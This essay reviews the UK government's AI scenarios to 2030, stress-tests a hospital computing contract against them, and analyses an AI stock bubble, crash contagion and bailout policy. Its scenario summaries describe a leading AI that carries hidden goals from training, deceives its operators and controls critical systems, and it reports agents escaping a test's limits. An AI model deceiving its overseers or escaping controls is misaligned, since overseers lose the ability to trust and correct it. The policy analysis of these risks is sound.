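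In the Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios, progress slows after 2028, and AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks, although it writes nearly all software. In Slow Burn, public opposition and worries about legal liability limit what organisations let AI do, job losses fall mostly on junior staff who do routine work, and defences generally keep up with cyberattacks. In Open Frontier, conflict disrupts the supply of computing power, and models that anyone can download and alter nearly catch up with the best private ones. Many more firms and countries benefit, as do criminals. AI runs hacking campaigns that last for weeks, operators occasionally lose control of their systems, and technology, finance and professional firms lay off many people. The world largely divides into American and Chinese spheres of influence.

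In both the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and can complete projects that would take an experienced worker a month or more. In Augmented Growth, people still supervise most of the work, firms use AI to produce more, and unemployment stays stable. Real wages grow as fast as they did in the 2000s. Allied countries agree on safety standards but struggle to verify compliance. In Transformation Economy, most firms automate many jobs that people can do remotely, and only half of the workers they replace find new jobs. Entry-level hiring collapses in many sectors, though demand for experienced experts holds up. Two American companies supply AI to nearly everyone. Productivity rises dramatically, but British growth falls because unemployed people spend less and much of the profit goes abroad.

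In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost all cognitive tasks from 2029. The economy grows as fast as in the boom after the Second World War, while unemployment exceeds recession levels. The United States and China are in an arms race and neglect safety. The leading AI system acquired hidden goals during training. It deceives the people who run it, and it controls critical systems.

The contrast between the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios is probably the most useful part of the set. It shows that even if an employment ministry knew exactly how capable AI would be in 2030, it would still not know whether to expect a boom or a slump.

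However, none of the scenarios combines very capable AI with low adoption. In every scenario where capability scores 3 or more, adoption scores at least 4. GO-Science acknowledges that the combination could occur if organisations, laws or public attitudes held back adoption. The 2023 set included such a scenario, Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 5 for capability and 2 for use, but GO-Science merged it into Take-Off. That was a pity, because 2026 has looked rather like Unpredictable Advanced AI. Models can do software tasks that take a person days, but most organisations have yet to deploy agents.

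### A stress test of a computing contract

GO-Science recommends three exercises. In backcasting, officials choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead to it. They can also test a plan against a sudden shock, such as the failure of a policy that everyone expected to work. In the third exercise, policy stress-testing, they test one policy against every scenario. In the 2023 version of the method, they ask four questions for each scenario: what would make the policy easier or harder to deliver, whether people in 2030 would consider it a success, who would gain and lose, and what officials would need to change now.

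Suppose that in 2027 a British health ministry is about to sign a five-year contract worth £100 million a year. An American company will supply a fixed amount of computing capacity together with its own AI models, which hospitals will use to read scans and draft letters. The ministry wants a reliable service at a predictable price.

| Scenario | What helps or hinders | Result in 2030 | What to change now |
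|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Suppliers compete on price; the public resists AI in health care | The ministry overpays for capacity it hardly uses | Commit to less, with a right to buy more |
| Open Frontier | Computing is scarce; free models are nearly as good; attacks are common | The capacity is valuable, but the supplier's models are not | Secure the right to run other models |
| Augmented Growth | Demand for computing exceeds supply; patients trust the service | A clear success | Keep the fixed price |
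| Transformation Economy | Two companies dominate and some rivals collapse | Depends on whether the ministry picked a survivor | Plan for the supplier's failure |
| Take-Off | Washington controls the best models; the leading one deceives its users | Good by the contract's own measures, and dangerous | Make sure hospitals can run without it |

Different people gain and lose in each scenario. In Slow Burn, the supplier gains at the taxpayer's expense. In Augmented Growth, the hospitals in the scheme have computing power that other public services are struggling to buy, so another ministry might reasonably object. In Transformation Economy, staff who used to draft the letters may lose their jobs, and if the supplier is one of the two survivors, it can charge more when the contract is renewed.

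The fixed price would lose the ministry money in one scenario and save it money in another. GO-Science gives no price forecasts, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the market price of the same capacity falls by 60 per cent in Slow Burn and doubles in Augmented Growth. Buying everything at market prices would then cost the ministry £40 million a year in Slow Burn and £200 million in Augmented Growth, while the contract would cost £100 million in both. As a compromise, the ministry could commit to half the capacity for £50 million a year and pay another £5 million a year for the right to buy the other half at today's price. If prices fell, it would buy the second half on the open market for £20 million and pay £75 million in all. If they doubled, it would use its right and pay £105 million. Compared with the full contract, the compromise would save £25 million a year if prices fell and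 cost an extra £5 million if they doubled.

Take-Off raises a different problem, because the system could meet every speed and accuracy target in the contract while hospitals came to depend on it and nobody could safely trust it. The ministry would need staff who could still read scans and someone with the authority to switch the system off, since adding targets to the contract would not help.

A good procurement lawyer would have asked for some of these changes without reading any scenarios, since protection against a supplier's collapse is ordinary prudence. But the lawyer might not have considered that a foreign government could restrict the models, or that the ministry might want the computing capacity long after it stopped wanting the software that came with it.

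### The missing probabilities

GO-Science puts no probabilities on its scenarios. It argues that collecting more data or calculating probabilities cannot resolve deep uncertainty, and that scenarios are useful because they make people consider futures they would otherwise dismiss. This argument has some merit. If GO-Science had given its Take-Off scenario a probability of 5 per cent, many departments would have stopped reading there, and there would have been little evidence for the number.

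A ministry still has to decide how much to spend, and the stress test alone cannot settle that. If the health ministry considers only the glut and the shortage, the compromise contract is cheaper on average whenever the chance of a glut is above one in six. To use that figure, officials only have to decide whether a glut is more or less likely than one in six, which is far easier than agreeing on an exact probability. If they don't discuss likelihood at all, some readers will treat five scenarios as equally likely and others will take the middle one as the forecast.

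GO-Science encourages the second habit by labelling the middle path a continuation of current trends. It also disclaims predictions but makes some, including that AI capabilities "will continue to increase" and that AI should become the main source of Britain's continued productivity growth. Both may be right, but a department that wanted to test its plans against AI progress stalling in 2027 would have to write that scenario itself.

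The Department of Health and Social Care chose its own weights when it adapted the 2026 scenarios for health and care, an exercise GO-Science published as a case study. The department took high AI capability as given and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, because it saw the question for the health service as how to deploy advanced AI, not whether such AI will exist. That assumption about capability is defensible, given how fast models have improved.

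But dropping the slow scenarios also removed the ones with low adoption. The remaining three score 4, 5 and 4 for adoption, although the department listed adoption as an uncertainty. In Slow Burn, public opposition keeps AI out of parts of health care, so that scenario would have best tested a plan to use AI widely in hospitals. The department did extend the other three along more extreme paths, but this tests its plans harder in only one direction. Britain's influenza plan before Covid-19 had a similar weakness, because officials had prepared in detail for a narrow range of events.

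### A Britain that never responds

The scenarios leave out new British government policies. If a scenario already included a regulation similar to the one a team was testing, the team could not tell what its own proposal had added. The omission matters little in the computing example, because one ministry's contract would not change world prices.

It matters much more for large policies. In Transformation Economy, unemployment reaches recession levels and tax revenue falls, but the government apparently does not respond. In its 2023 set, GO-Science itself called it "implausible" that Britain would do nothing before 2030. A treasury that tested a major new benefit against this scenario would have to rewrite the scenario, because the benefit would support spending, and falling spending is part of why growth is so weak. The scenario's unemployment is best read as what might happen without a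 response, but a newspaper could easily report it as what the government expects.

The rule also limits what readers can conclude from the scenarios. GO-Science lists as a key finding that AI could cause serious and perhaps existential harm "without government intervention". The scenarios cannot show that intervention would help, because none of them includes any. In 2023 the team also deliberately left out futures that were mostly favourable, because most of its experts thought that reaching one would require government action. Augmented Growth partly corrects this, but it bends the rule. Its safety standards come from an agreement among allies including the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain, and it is hard to see how Britain could join such an agreement without a policy.

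### How quickly the evidence dates

Scenario work is slow compared with AI development. GO-Science included a range of AI scenarios in a paper of October 2023, but did not publish the full report, dated January 2024, until April 2025. One of the scenarios, AI Disappoints, had an "AI bust" in 2025, in which investors fled after developers delayed several well-known systems. Spending by the largest technology firms instead kept rising that year. GO-Science's 2026 scenarios also include market corrections, now set in 2028.

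The bottom of the 2023 capability scale is just as outdated. Its lowest plausible outcome for 2030 was AI that could only respond to requests, but companies were already using agents by 2026.

The 2026 set is also starting to date, because it relied on METR time horizons of up to 12 hours that doubled about every seven months, and both figures were out of date by November. On the slowest of GO-Science's three paths, AI in 2030 completes software tasks that would take an experienced person days. METR's latest figure of 27 hours is already more than three working days. On the middle path, AI completes projects of a month or longer. A working month is about 167 hours, or 2.6 doublings from 27 hours, so models would reach that length around September 2027 at the recent pace, or in mid-2028 at the older seven-month pace.

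These figures suggest that the bottom of the capability scale is again too low, at least for programming. GO-Science rightly warns against extrapolating from METR's tasks to ordinary office work, so the figures do not show that the slow scenarios are wrong about jobs or adoption.

Relevant events can also occur soon after a report is published. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee to the minister for AI, noted that several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test in July 2026, a month after GO-Science published its report. In the Slow Burn scenario, the typical accident is an agent deleting somebody's emails, and serious loss of control happens only in riskier scenarios. An escape from a test is less serious than an escape in a power station, but an official might still want to know whether it made Open Frontier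 or Take-Off more likely. GO-Science tells departments to work out what to monitor but does not supply a list.

Other groups have the same trouble. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) also used morphological analysis to build the five scenarios in *Advanced AI*, written for the Centre for Future Generations. They began in August 2024 and revised the text to keep up with new developments, but stopped adding them in April 2025, three months before publication. They also regularly exchanged ideas and criticism with other organisations writing AI scenarios. This probably improved the work, but it means a minister should not treat two similar sets of scenarios as independent confirmation of each other.

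GO-Science replies that scenarios are meant to test plans, not to predict. That works as a defence of individual details. A scenario with a market correction in 2028 can reveal that a contract has no provision for a supplier's bankruptcy, and that flaw is just as real if the correction comes in 2031 or never. The defence works less well if the whole range of scenarios is wrong. Scenarios can only reveal weaknesses that show up in at least one of them, so if AI in 2030 falls outside all five, a plan could pass every test and still fail.

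The 2030 horizon makes this worse. It was about seven years away when GO-Science began in 2023 and less than four when it published the update. Transformation Economy and Take-Off do not reach their most disruptive stage until 2029, which leaves about a year to observe the consequences. GO-Science adds a short outlook to 2040 for each scenario, but a ministry planning a medical school or power station that will still be in use in 2050 would get little from the detailed part, which ends in 2030.

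### Whether departments changed anything

GO-Science reports that departments across government have used the scenarios and that demand for them is regular. An example of a budget, contract or law that changed because of them would be stronger evidence, but GO-Science's 2026 report gives none.

The health department's case study is the most detailed account. Staff interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from AI companies, coded the transcripts by theme, and used the results to make the scenarios more credible and more relevant to health care. The department wanted to find weak points in current strategies and identify actions that would work in several futures. The case study documents better scenarios, but it does not identify a strategy that the department rewrote.

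GO-Science sets itself a higher standard than this. One criterion its chief scientific adviser uses to choose new projects, according to GO-Science's *Foresight projects*, is whether the work could inform a "significant, identifiable policy outcome". GO-Science's *Futures tools and methods* (2024) collects case studies from departments and industry, each with a section on impact. The collection is a natural place to look for changed decisions, but it probably favours successes because GO-Science both promotes the tools and publishes the cases. Departments that ran a workshop and then carried on as before also have little reason to write it up.

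The scenarios may have had an effect even though no example has been published. Advice to ministers is often confidential, and a plan that passes all five tests should not change. Much of the benefit may also be hard to trace. For example, an official who has spent a day thinking about Take-Off might ask a supplier a better question a year later. Finding out more would take little effort. A department could file its plan before and after the exercise and record which changes the scenarios had prompted. After 20 or 30 such exercises, GO-Science would know whether they usually changed anything, and which scenarios led to the changes.

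Finland has gone further in making someone outside the ministries responsible for finding out whether scenarios change decisions. According to the OECD, a Government Foresight Group helps prepare the national Report on the Future and the ministries' own futures reviews. Sitra, an independent futures fund, reports directly to Parliament, which also receives assessments of how effective Sitra's work has been. Members of Parliament can therefore ask what the foresight achieved without relying on the departments that commissioned it. This is a better arrangement, but it does not show that scenarios have changed Finnish ministries' decisions.

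## Why some technologies produce bubbles and how authorities prepare for a crash

In GO-Science's scenarios, AI share prices fall in 2028, but finance ministries may have less time than that to prepare. Chinese AI shares crashed between the summer and autumn of 2026, and American technology shares lost trillions of dollars in one week that November. Economists still disagree about why some technologies produce bubbles and others do not. They know more about how a crash spreads to lenders, households and the public finances, so authorities can prepare for a crash without being able to predict it.

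### Technologies with and without bubbles

Most studies of bubbles look only at bubbles, so they can't show whether technologies that didn't produce one had the same features. Goldfarb and Kirsch therefore studied 58 technologies that appeared between 1850 and 1970, including some that speculators had ignored. They took the technologies from research on long waves of economic growth, which limited their freedom to pick cases that suited a theory.

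For each technology, Goldfarb and Kirsch read old newspapers and business histories to find out how people expected to make money from it. They found no speculation in insulin, despite its dramatic effects on children's health. Radio had a boom and a bust, as did the telephone and television to a lesser degree.

They conclude that four conditions together make a bubble more likely. One is uncertainty about who will profit. Early investors in cars, for example, could not know whether profits would come from cars or tyres. Another is "pure-play" companies, whose fortunes depend almost entirely on the new technology, so investors can bet on it directly. A third is a persuasive story that leads many people to make the same bet, such as the dot-com idea of getting big fast, which eToys followed.

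The last condition is a supply of inexperienced investors. In the dot-com boom, customers of the online broker E*Trade were over seven times more likely to trade with borrowed money than customers of Merrill Lynch, a traditional firm. Venture capitalists with less than five years in the business also made a growing share of investments, from 10 per cent in the early 1990s to 40 per cent by 2000. The NASDAQ, an American share index with many technology companies, then lost nearly 77 per cent of its value in two and a half years. Adjusted for inflation, it did not recover until 2018.

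The theory is partly circular. Goldfarb and Kirsch call a large rise and fall in prices a "boom and bust", and call it a bubble only if many novices were investing and a recognisable story went with it. Two of the theory's four causes are therefore part of the definition, so finding novices in every bubble is not evidence for the theory. A fairer test is whether the conditions predict booms and busts. The record there is mixed, since the book discusses technologies that should have produced a bubble and didn't. Goldfarb and Kirsch also tried the conditions on 30 more recent technologies, from personal computers to keyhole surgery.

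The book came out in 2019, before the current boom, but most of its conditions fit AI. Nobody knows whether the profits will go to chip makers, model developers or the businesses that use the models. AI also has a persuasive story. Early in 2026, the head of AI at Microsoft predicted that AI would fully automate most professional office tasks within 12 to 18 months, according to *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report by Matthew Scherer for the Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopolies.

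The AI boom matches the inexperienced-investor condition less closely, at least in the United States. Analysts at the US Treasury found that fewer small investors were backing AI than had backed internet companies, according to NOTUS's *Treasury Has an Internal Report Warning About the Dangers* (2026). One reason may be that OpenAI and Anthropic, the best-known pure-play companies, were privately owned for most of the boom. In its July *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England said it expected both to sell shares to the public. Such listings strengthen two of the four conditions, pure-play companies and inexperienced investors, because they let ordinary savers buy shares in businesses that work only on AI.

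### Whether rational investors could cause a bubble

The economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi argued in 2009 that share prices could soar and collapse even if every investor were rational. Someone who owns shares in an experimental technology can offset its failure with other shares. Once the whole economy depends on the technology, its failure would hurt nearly every company, so other shares offer much less protection. Investors then want a higher return for the extra risk, so they pay less for the shares.

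This can cause good news to lower share prices. Suppose investors expect a share to be worth $200 in ten years and want a return of 7 per cent a year. They will pay about $102 for it. They then learn that everyone will soon adopt the technology. They now expect the share to be worth $220 but want a return of 9 per cent a year, so they will pay only about $93. The price has fallen by about 9 per cent even though the company's prospects have improved.

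If this theory is right, a crash in AI shares could mean that AI is succeeding. But Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran Pástor and Veronesi's code and found that the crash depends on an unrealistic assumption. In the simpler of the model's two versions, the economy can adopt the technology only on a single date fixed in advance. In the more realistic version, it can adopt at any time. With the original settings, share prices crash in the simpler version but rise throughout in the more realistic one.

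The difference comes from how suddenly expectations can change. Gutierrez and Ready show that the model's share price is approximately

log(price) = w × log(price if adoption happens now) + (1 − w) × log(price if it never happens)

where w is the share of the remaining years that investors expect to come after adoption. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the share is worth $60 if adoption happens now and $100 if it never does, and that 20 years remain. The single chance to adopt is a year away. If the probability of adoption is 10 per cent, w is 0.095 and the price is about $95. If good news raises the probability to 90 per cent, w jumps to 0.855 and the price drops to about $65. Expected profits would have to rise by almost half to make up for that. When adoption can happen at any time, the same sort of news might move the expected date from six years away to five and a half. That lowers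 the price by only about 1.3 per cent, and higher expected profits would easily outweigh it.

Pástor and Veronesi had said that the two versions behaved very similarly, but for the realistic one they reported only the ratio of a company's market value to its book value (the value of its assets in the accounts). That ratio rises and falls like a bubble, but only because book value eventually grows faster than the share price.

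Gutierrez and Ready also looked at the dot-com crash. The theory predicts that prices fall while expected profits are still rising, but the profitability of NASDAQ companies was falling steeply. In March 2026, AI companies' profits and share prices were rising together, at a stage when prices should already have been falling under the theory. Nobody can observe how likely investors thought adoption was, so this is not a formal statistical test, and Gutierrez and Ready acknowledge that extreme settings can still produce a crash. Even so, the rational account now looks like a poor explanation of the dot-com crash, the best-known case it was meant to explain.

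### A bubble in some parts of AI

In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, Wang and Chen (2026) argue that it is a mistake to ask whether "AI" as a whole is a bubble, because the industry has several layers with different finances. They compare each asset's price with an estimate of its fundamental value, meaning what its future profits are worth today. A gap between the two is suspicious, especially if it persists and grows while prices accelerate and customers pay little.

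Small changes in assumptions can remove the gap between a share's price and its estimated value. A payment that grows steadily for ever is worth next year's amount divided by the difference between the return investors want and the growth rate. For example, a share might pay $4 next year, and investors might want a return of 8 per cent. The share is worth $100 if the payments grow by 4 per cent a year, and $160 if they grow by 5.5 per cent. At a price of $150, it is 50 per cent overpriced on the first forecast and slightly underpriced on the second, and no one can know in advance which forecast is right.

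Wang and Chen conclude that, as of May 2026, AI was a real technological revolution with bubbles in some places. They are most suspicious of speculative data-centre projects, highly valued private model developers and software companies with thin profits, and less worried about the largest equipment suppliers. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had just reported quarterly revenue of $81.6 billion, including $75.2 billion from data centres.

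That conclusion is sensible, though it rests on a review of existing evidence and not on the tests that the paper proposes. It may also understate how much the layers depend on each other. Nvidia's sales are real, but much of the money comes from companies building data centres in the hope of future AI revenue. If those companies stop their speculative projects, they will also stop ordering chips, and Nvidia's fundamental value will fall.

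Wang and Chen also cite a 2019 study in which Greenwood and colleagues found that industries whose share prices had risen sharply were more likely to crash but did not necessarily earn lower returns on average. An investor who sold shares in all these industries might therefore have gained nothing, but a bank regulator would still have been right to prepare, because regulators have to deal with the crashes and get no share of the gains.

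### How a fall in share prices would spread

Bank of England staff have worked through a scenario in which investors lose faith in AI's profitability and the American stock market falls by 45 per cent over six quarters. Credit spreads, the extra interest that companies pay compared with governments, rise by 3.5 percentage points, and the dollar weakens. British GDP falls by 2.2 percentage points. Wider credit spreads account for about half of the effect on GDP, and lower share prices for about 36 per cent.

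AI companies made up about half the value of the S&P 500, the main American share index, in June 2026, up from about a quarter in 2022. The index covers about half the value of the world's listed shares, so these companies accounted for roughly a quarter of the world total. Borrowing makes a fall in share prices steeper, and hedge funds, which invest for wealthy clients and institutions, had increased their borrowing against shares by about 40 per cent in a year.

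Some funds sold to small investors also have to sell when prices fall. Suppose a fund promises twice the daily return on AI shares. With $100 million of its investors' money, it holds $200 million of shares. If the shares drop by 10 per cent, they are worth $180 million, and the investors' stake is down to $80 million. To hold twice that stake, the fund must cut its holding to $160 million, so it sells $20 million of shares while prices are falling. These funds are still small. They hold about $200 billion in the United States, compared with $15 trillion in ordinary share funds.

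**Data centres.** In 2025 the investment AI companies needed outgrew their cash flow, and they began to borrow heavily. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives the Bank of England's estimate that the largest technology firms will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025. These firms' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments, such as long leases and guarantees, exceed $4 trillion.

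Most of these firms have excellent credit ratings, so weaker borrowers would probably default first. In the first half of 2026, AI companies issued 41 per cent of new American high-yield bonds, which come from riskier companies, excluding bonds that replaced old debt. Many data-centre loans run for more than ten years, but a building that cannot house the newest chips may lose its value much sooner. The tenant could then leave, and the lender might find nobody else who wants the building.

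Circular deals add to the risk. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company that spends it all on the chip maker's products, the chip maker's sales rise by $10 billion without any money from an outside customer. The chip maker loses those sales when it stops investing.

**Private credit.** Investment funds also lend directly to companies, which is known as private credit. The Bank cites an OECD estimate that the share of private credit going to AI investment rose from 9 per cent in 2024 to 34 per cent in 2025. Funds cannot sell these loans quickly, so they may have to stop investors from withdrawing money. Several funds open to small investors had already limited withdrawals by July 2026, though not necessarily because of AI.

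Banks can lose money on AI without lending to an AI company, because they lend to hedge funds and private-credit funds that are exposed to AI. The Bank warns that firms may not know the full extent of their exposure.

People spend less when their shares lose value. In *After the AI Bubble Crashes*, Baker (2026) uses the common estimate that Americans cut their annual spending by about 3 cents for each dollar of share wealth they lose. A 45 per cent fall in the American stock market, which Baker values at about $80 trillion, would wipe out $36 trillion and reduce spending by almost $1.1 trillion a year, a little over 3 per cent of American GDP. The true figure may be lower, since foreigners own some of those shares and many households never spent their gains. Baker adds that the economy would lose close to $1 trillion a year of AI investment, although much of that money is spent on imports.

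After a crash, governments collect less tax because profits, bonuses and capital gains fall, and they spend more on the unemployed. If a government collects 40 per cent of GDP in tax and revenue falls in line with the economy, a 2.2 per cent fall in GDP costs it about 0.9 per cent of GDP. Revenue from capital gains would probably fall much faster than the economy. The same fall in GDP would raise a debt of 100 per cent of GDP to about 102 per cent, even without new borrowing. Investors expect AI to raise growth and make public debts easier to bear, so disappointment could raise governments' borrowing costs just as they needed to borrow.

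### How a bank stress test works

A stress test estimates whether banks could survive losses like these and keep lending. It starts with a bank's capital, the money its owners lose before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Regulators divide this by the bank's assets, counting risky loans more heavily than safe ones. They then specify a hypothetical recession, estimate how many borrowers would default, and check whether the ratio stays above a minimum.

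In a hypothetical example, a bank has £14 billion of capital and £100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a capital ratio of 14 per cent. In the imagined recession it loses £6 billion on loans but earns £2 billion from its other business, which leaves £10 billion of capital. Its remaining borrowers look riskier, so its risk-weighted assets rise to £110 billion. The ratio falls to about 9.1 per cent. If the minimum is 7 per cent, the bank passes with about £2.3 billion to spare. If it had lost £9 billion on loans, the ratio would have fallen to 6.4 per cent, and the regulator could have made the bank raise more capital.

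The Bank of England relied on its 2025 Bank Capital Stress Test and another test from 2024 to judge whether British banks could withstand an AI crash. Its staff estimated that the damage to the British economy would be no worse than in either test. The banks had come through both, so the Bank concluded that they could withstand an AI crash too.

The shortcut is reasonable, but two recessions of the same size can hurt different lenders. A test of a general downturn might show large losses on mortgages and loans to small businesses, whereas an AI crash could concentrate losses in data centres and private credit. The 2025 test also came before most of the borrowing of 2026. In the AI scenario, the markets for British and American government debt kept working well, and the Bank says the consequences could have been more serious if they had not. The Bank is running a separate exercise on how stress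 would spread through private markets, which a test of banks alone would miss.

Regulators can also make banks build up capital in good times for use in bad ones. The Bank requires an extra buffer of 2 per cent on British lending, which would be £2 billion for the bank in the example if all its loans were in Britain. In a crisis the Bank can cancel the requirement so that lenders can use the capital to absorb losses and keep lending to sound businesses. But the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk* reported that the Bank decided in December 2025 to lower its benchmark for bank capital from 2027 to encourage lending. Cheaper loans may be worth having, but the timing was awkward because the Bank was also warning of the risk of an AI bubble.

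### How official warnings have changed

The Bank of England's worry has shifted from share prices to debt. Its *Financial Stability Report* (December 2025) said American shares were close to their most stretched since the dot-com bubble. It cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half the money coming from outside the companies. By July 2026, analysts' forecasts of the largest firms' capital spending in 2028 had risen from under $600 billion to over $1 trillion. The Bank still thought modest outstanding debts had contained the danger, but it said this was changing quickly.

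In November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that trouble in one market had become more likely to spread to others. The same month, NASDAQ companies lost more than $4 trillion of market value in a week, then recovered part of it. Hedge funds made the fall worse by reducing their borrowing, but other markets were largely unaffected. This is mildly encouraging, though a week-long fall is a much weaker test than an 18-month one would be.

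The US government has been more optimistic in public than some of its own analysts. In July 2026 NOTUS, a Washington news organisation, revealed a draft in which career Treasury staff warned that a downturn in AI would affect stock markets, private credit, chip makers, cloud providers and utilities. They thought the immediate crash would be milder than the dot-com one, because many leading AI companies are mature and profitable. They expected businesses to cut back afterwards and the economy to grow more slowly.

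The draft was awaiting formal approval when NOTUS obtained it. A Treasury spokesperson said its findings were unvetted and did not represent the department's policies or views. The spokesperson said the department's official position was that AI would be "a key driver of America's new Golden Age". The draft is therefore evidence only of what some experienced officials thought.

Individuals are also more exposed to AI losses than the analysts' reasoning suggests. The analysts argued that if fewer individuals hold AI investments, more of the losses will fall on the institutions that keep the financial system stable. But many of those institutions manage individuals' savings. The Open Markets Institute notes that about 60 per cent of Americans own shares, and anyone with a fund that tracks the S&P 500 has about half of that investment in AI companies, whether they chose to or not.

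Better information would help whichever forecast is right. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed a bill that would make financial firms tell the Treasury how exposed they are to the AI build-out. Regulators cannot test for losses on loans they do not know about, and collecting the figures now costs far less than discovering them in a crisis.

### China's crash

China's AI shares have already crashed. *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026), a Reuters analysis published by The Straits Times, reported on 27 October that the STAR50, an index of leading Chinese AI and chip companies, had fallen by 40 per cent in less than four months and that investors had lost about $480 billion. This loss is 40 per cent of $1.2 trillion, Baker's figure for the index's value before the crash.

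Goldfarb and Kirsch's conditions fit this case well. Small investors dominate the Chinese market, and they applied for 8,000 times as many shares in the robot maker Unitree as were on offer to them. One told Reuters that state-backed funds' stake in Unitree had made the investment look officially approved. Unitree's share price halved within about three months of the first day of trading in August. Chinese regulators had tried to prevent this kind of boom by restricting borrowing and fast computerised trading, and state-backed investors had sold shares to slow the rise. Prices still crashed, though these measures may have left fewer people with debts they could not repay.

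Reuters found no obvious trigger for the fall, though traders mentioned high prices, tax bills and the threat that America and other countries would ban Chinese equipment from their data centres. At its peak the index traded at nearly 250 times its companies' earnings over the previous year. After the fall it still traded at about 100 times earnings, compared with 30 for the largest NASDAQ companies. If the price and this ratio peaked at the same time, earnings rose by about half while prices were falling. The simpler explanation is that investors expected later profits to disappoint, although this also looks like the pattern Pástor and Veronesi predicted.

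Baker points out that Chinese AI was gaining world market share during the crash. An official who judged the technology by the stock index would have concluded that it was failing, even though more people were using it.

The Chinese crash is only a limited guide to what would happen in America. By Baker's figures, AI-related companies worldwide are worth well over $25 trillion, about 20 times as much as the Chinese index before its fall. The American boom also relies increasingly on debt, which spreads losses beyond shareholders to lenders when borrowers cannot repay.

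### Whether to rule out bailouts now

Scherer's *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse* argues that politicians are preparing for the wrong crisis. In Scherer's view, fears of mass unemployment or extinction are speculative because large language models cannot tell truth from plausible text, while the financial danger is already here. Many loans for data centres fall due within a few years, so even if AI eventually transforms the economy, a crash could come first if the change is slower than lenders expect.

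The argument about loans is persuasive, and it does not depend on Scherer's low opinion of the technology. The rest is out of date. Scherer relies on a 2025 study in which AI slowed programmers down, but models can now complete software tasks many times longer than they could then. Even the Bank of England, a financial regulator, sees dangers beyond a fall in share prices. It said in November that AI agents were making cyberattacks and operational failures a more prominent threat to financial stability.

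Scherer wants governments to rule out bailouts before anyone asks for one. A bailout can be open, such as a loan guarantee or a purchase of shares, or hidden, such as relief from taxes or legal duties. The Open Markets Institute's report treats two remarks from November 2025 as early hints of a bailout. OpenAI's chief financial officer suggested a federal "backstop" for AI infrastructure, then backed away from the idea after public anger. Weeks later David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession.

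A crash can become more likely when lenders expect the government to rescue them. Suppose a loan to a data centre has an 80 per cent chance of earning the lender $10 million and a 20 per cent chance of losing it $60 million. The lender would lose $4 million on average, so it refuses. If it believes the government will cover half of any loss, it expects to gain $2 million on average and makes the loan. Taxpayers then bear part of the risk of a project that is no better than before.

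Scherer's other arguments are hard to reconcile. The report says that technology companies are not like banks and that their collapse would not bring a comparable risk of contagion. But *The AI bubble could burst*, a newspaper article Scherer co-wrote, says that the economic harm could be worse than in 2008. These claims could both be true if the harm came through lost wealth and investment and few lenders failed. That would support spending to revive the economy, but it would not closely resemble the 2008 crisis, in which failing lenders were central. Neither the Treasury draft nor the Bank's scenario describes anything that severe, although both allow that the outcome could be worse than they describe.

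The main problem with promising no bailouts is that a government may break the promise. If insurers could not pay pensions, or hospitals were about to lose software they depended on, ministers would be under great pressure to act, and lenders know this. A promise that lenders do not believe will not make them more careful. It could even do harm if officials believed it and made no plans, because a rescue improvised over a weekend tends to be generous to whoever takes part in the negotiations.

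To get round this, Baker proposes protecting the people who depend on a company while letting its owners lose their money. In bankruptcy, shareholders lose everything, but the useful parts of the business can keep operating. Deposit insurance already allows American regulators to restructure a failed bank while its customers keep access to their accounts. Baker wants the federal government to ensure that most annuities, which provide many people's retirement income, are paid in full if an insurer fails, but not to compensate people who lose money on AI shares. A government that has made these arrangements in advance can let a company fail more easily, so its promise not to rescue the owners is more believable.

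Some losses would still fall on the public. Paying annuities would rescue policyholders, but it would also help insurers that took too much risk to attract customers. Baker would also spend heavily on health, education and clean energy to replace the lost demand, arguing that a country that prints its own currency can do so until inflation becomes a problem. In 2026 that limit might be close. The Bank reported in November that conflict in the Middle East was raising inflation and that government borrowing costs in several rich countries were near their highest for two decades. Unemployment after a crash would reduce the pressure on prices, but a finance ministry might not be able to borrow as cheaply as it did after 2008.

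Other plans would put the failed investments to use. *After the AI Crash* (2026) proposes that the US Congress turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud, a computing service for research and other public purposes. It also proposes expanding unemployment insurance and creating a digital version of the Works Progress Administration, which employed millions of Americans during the Depression. Abandoned data centres could be a bargain for universities, but their chips age quickly and use a lot of electricity. A government would need to know who wanted the computing power before buying the data centres.

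### AI after a crash

Existing AI models would work as well after a crash as before it, and the data centres needed to run them would still be there. If the owners of the data centres went bankrupt, new owners would pay less for them and could charge less for computing, which might allow businesses that had found AI too expensive to start using it.

The dangers of AI would remain after a crash. People who had already downloaded an open-weight model, which anyone may copy and alter, could keep using it for cyberattacks after its developer closed. A company short of cash might also cut safety testing before it cut products that bring in revenue. West (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee that the industry's incentives could do great damage "whether or not the 'AI bubble' bursts", citing higher prices and lost jobs. A finance ministry may be able to stand down its crisis team once markets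 recover, but the departments responsible for employment and security would still have most of their work to do.

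## How governments prepare for changes in jobs and public finances

A finance ministry has to estimate how much AI will add to economic growth, even if it doubts the claims made about AI. Every budget forecast includes a figure for growth, and leaving AI out amounts to predicting that it will add nothing. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which forecasts the US budget for Congress, assumes a very small effect. Other economists have calculated what would happen to jobs, taxes and debt if the effect were five or ten times larger. Governments are starting to collect the data they would need to choose between these forecasts.

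### From a claim about AI to a line in the budget

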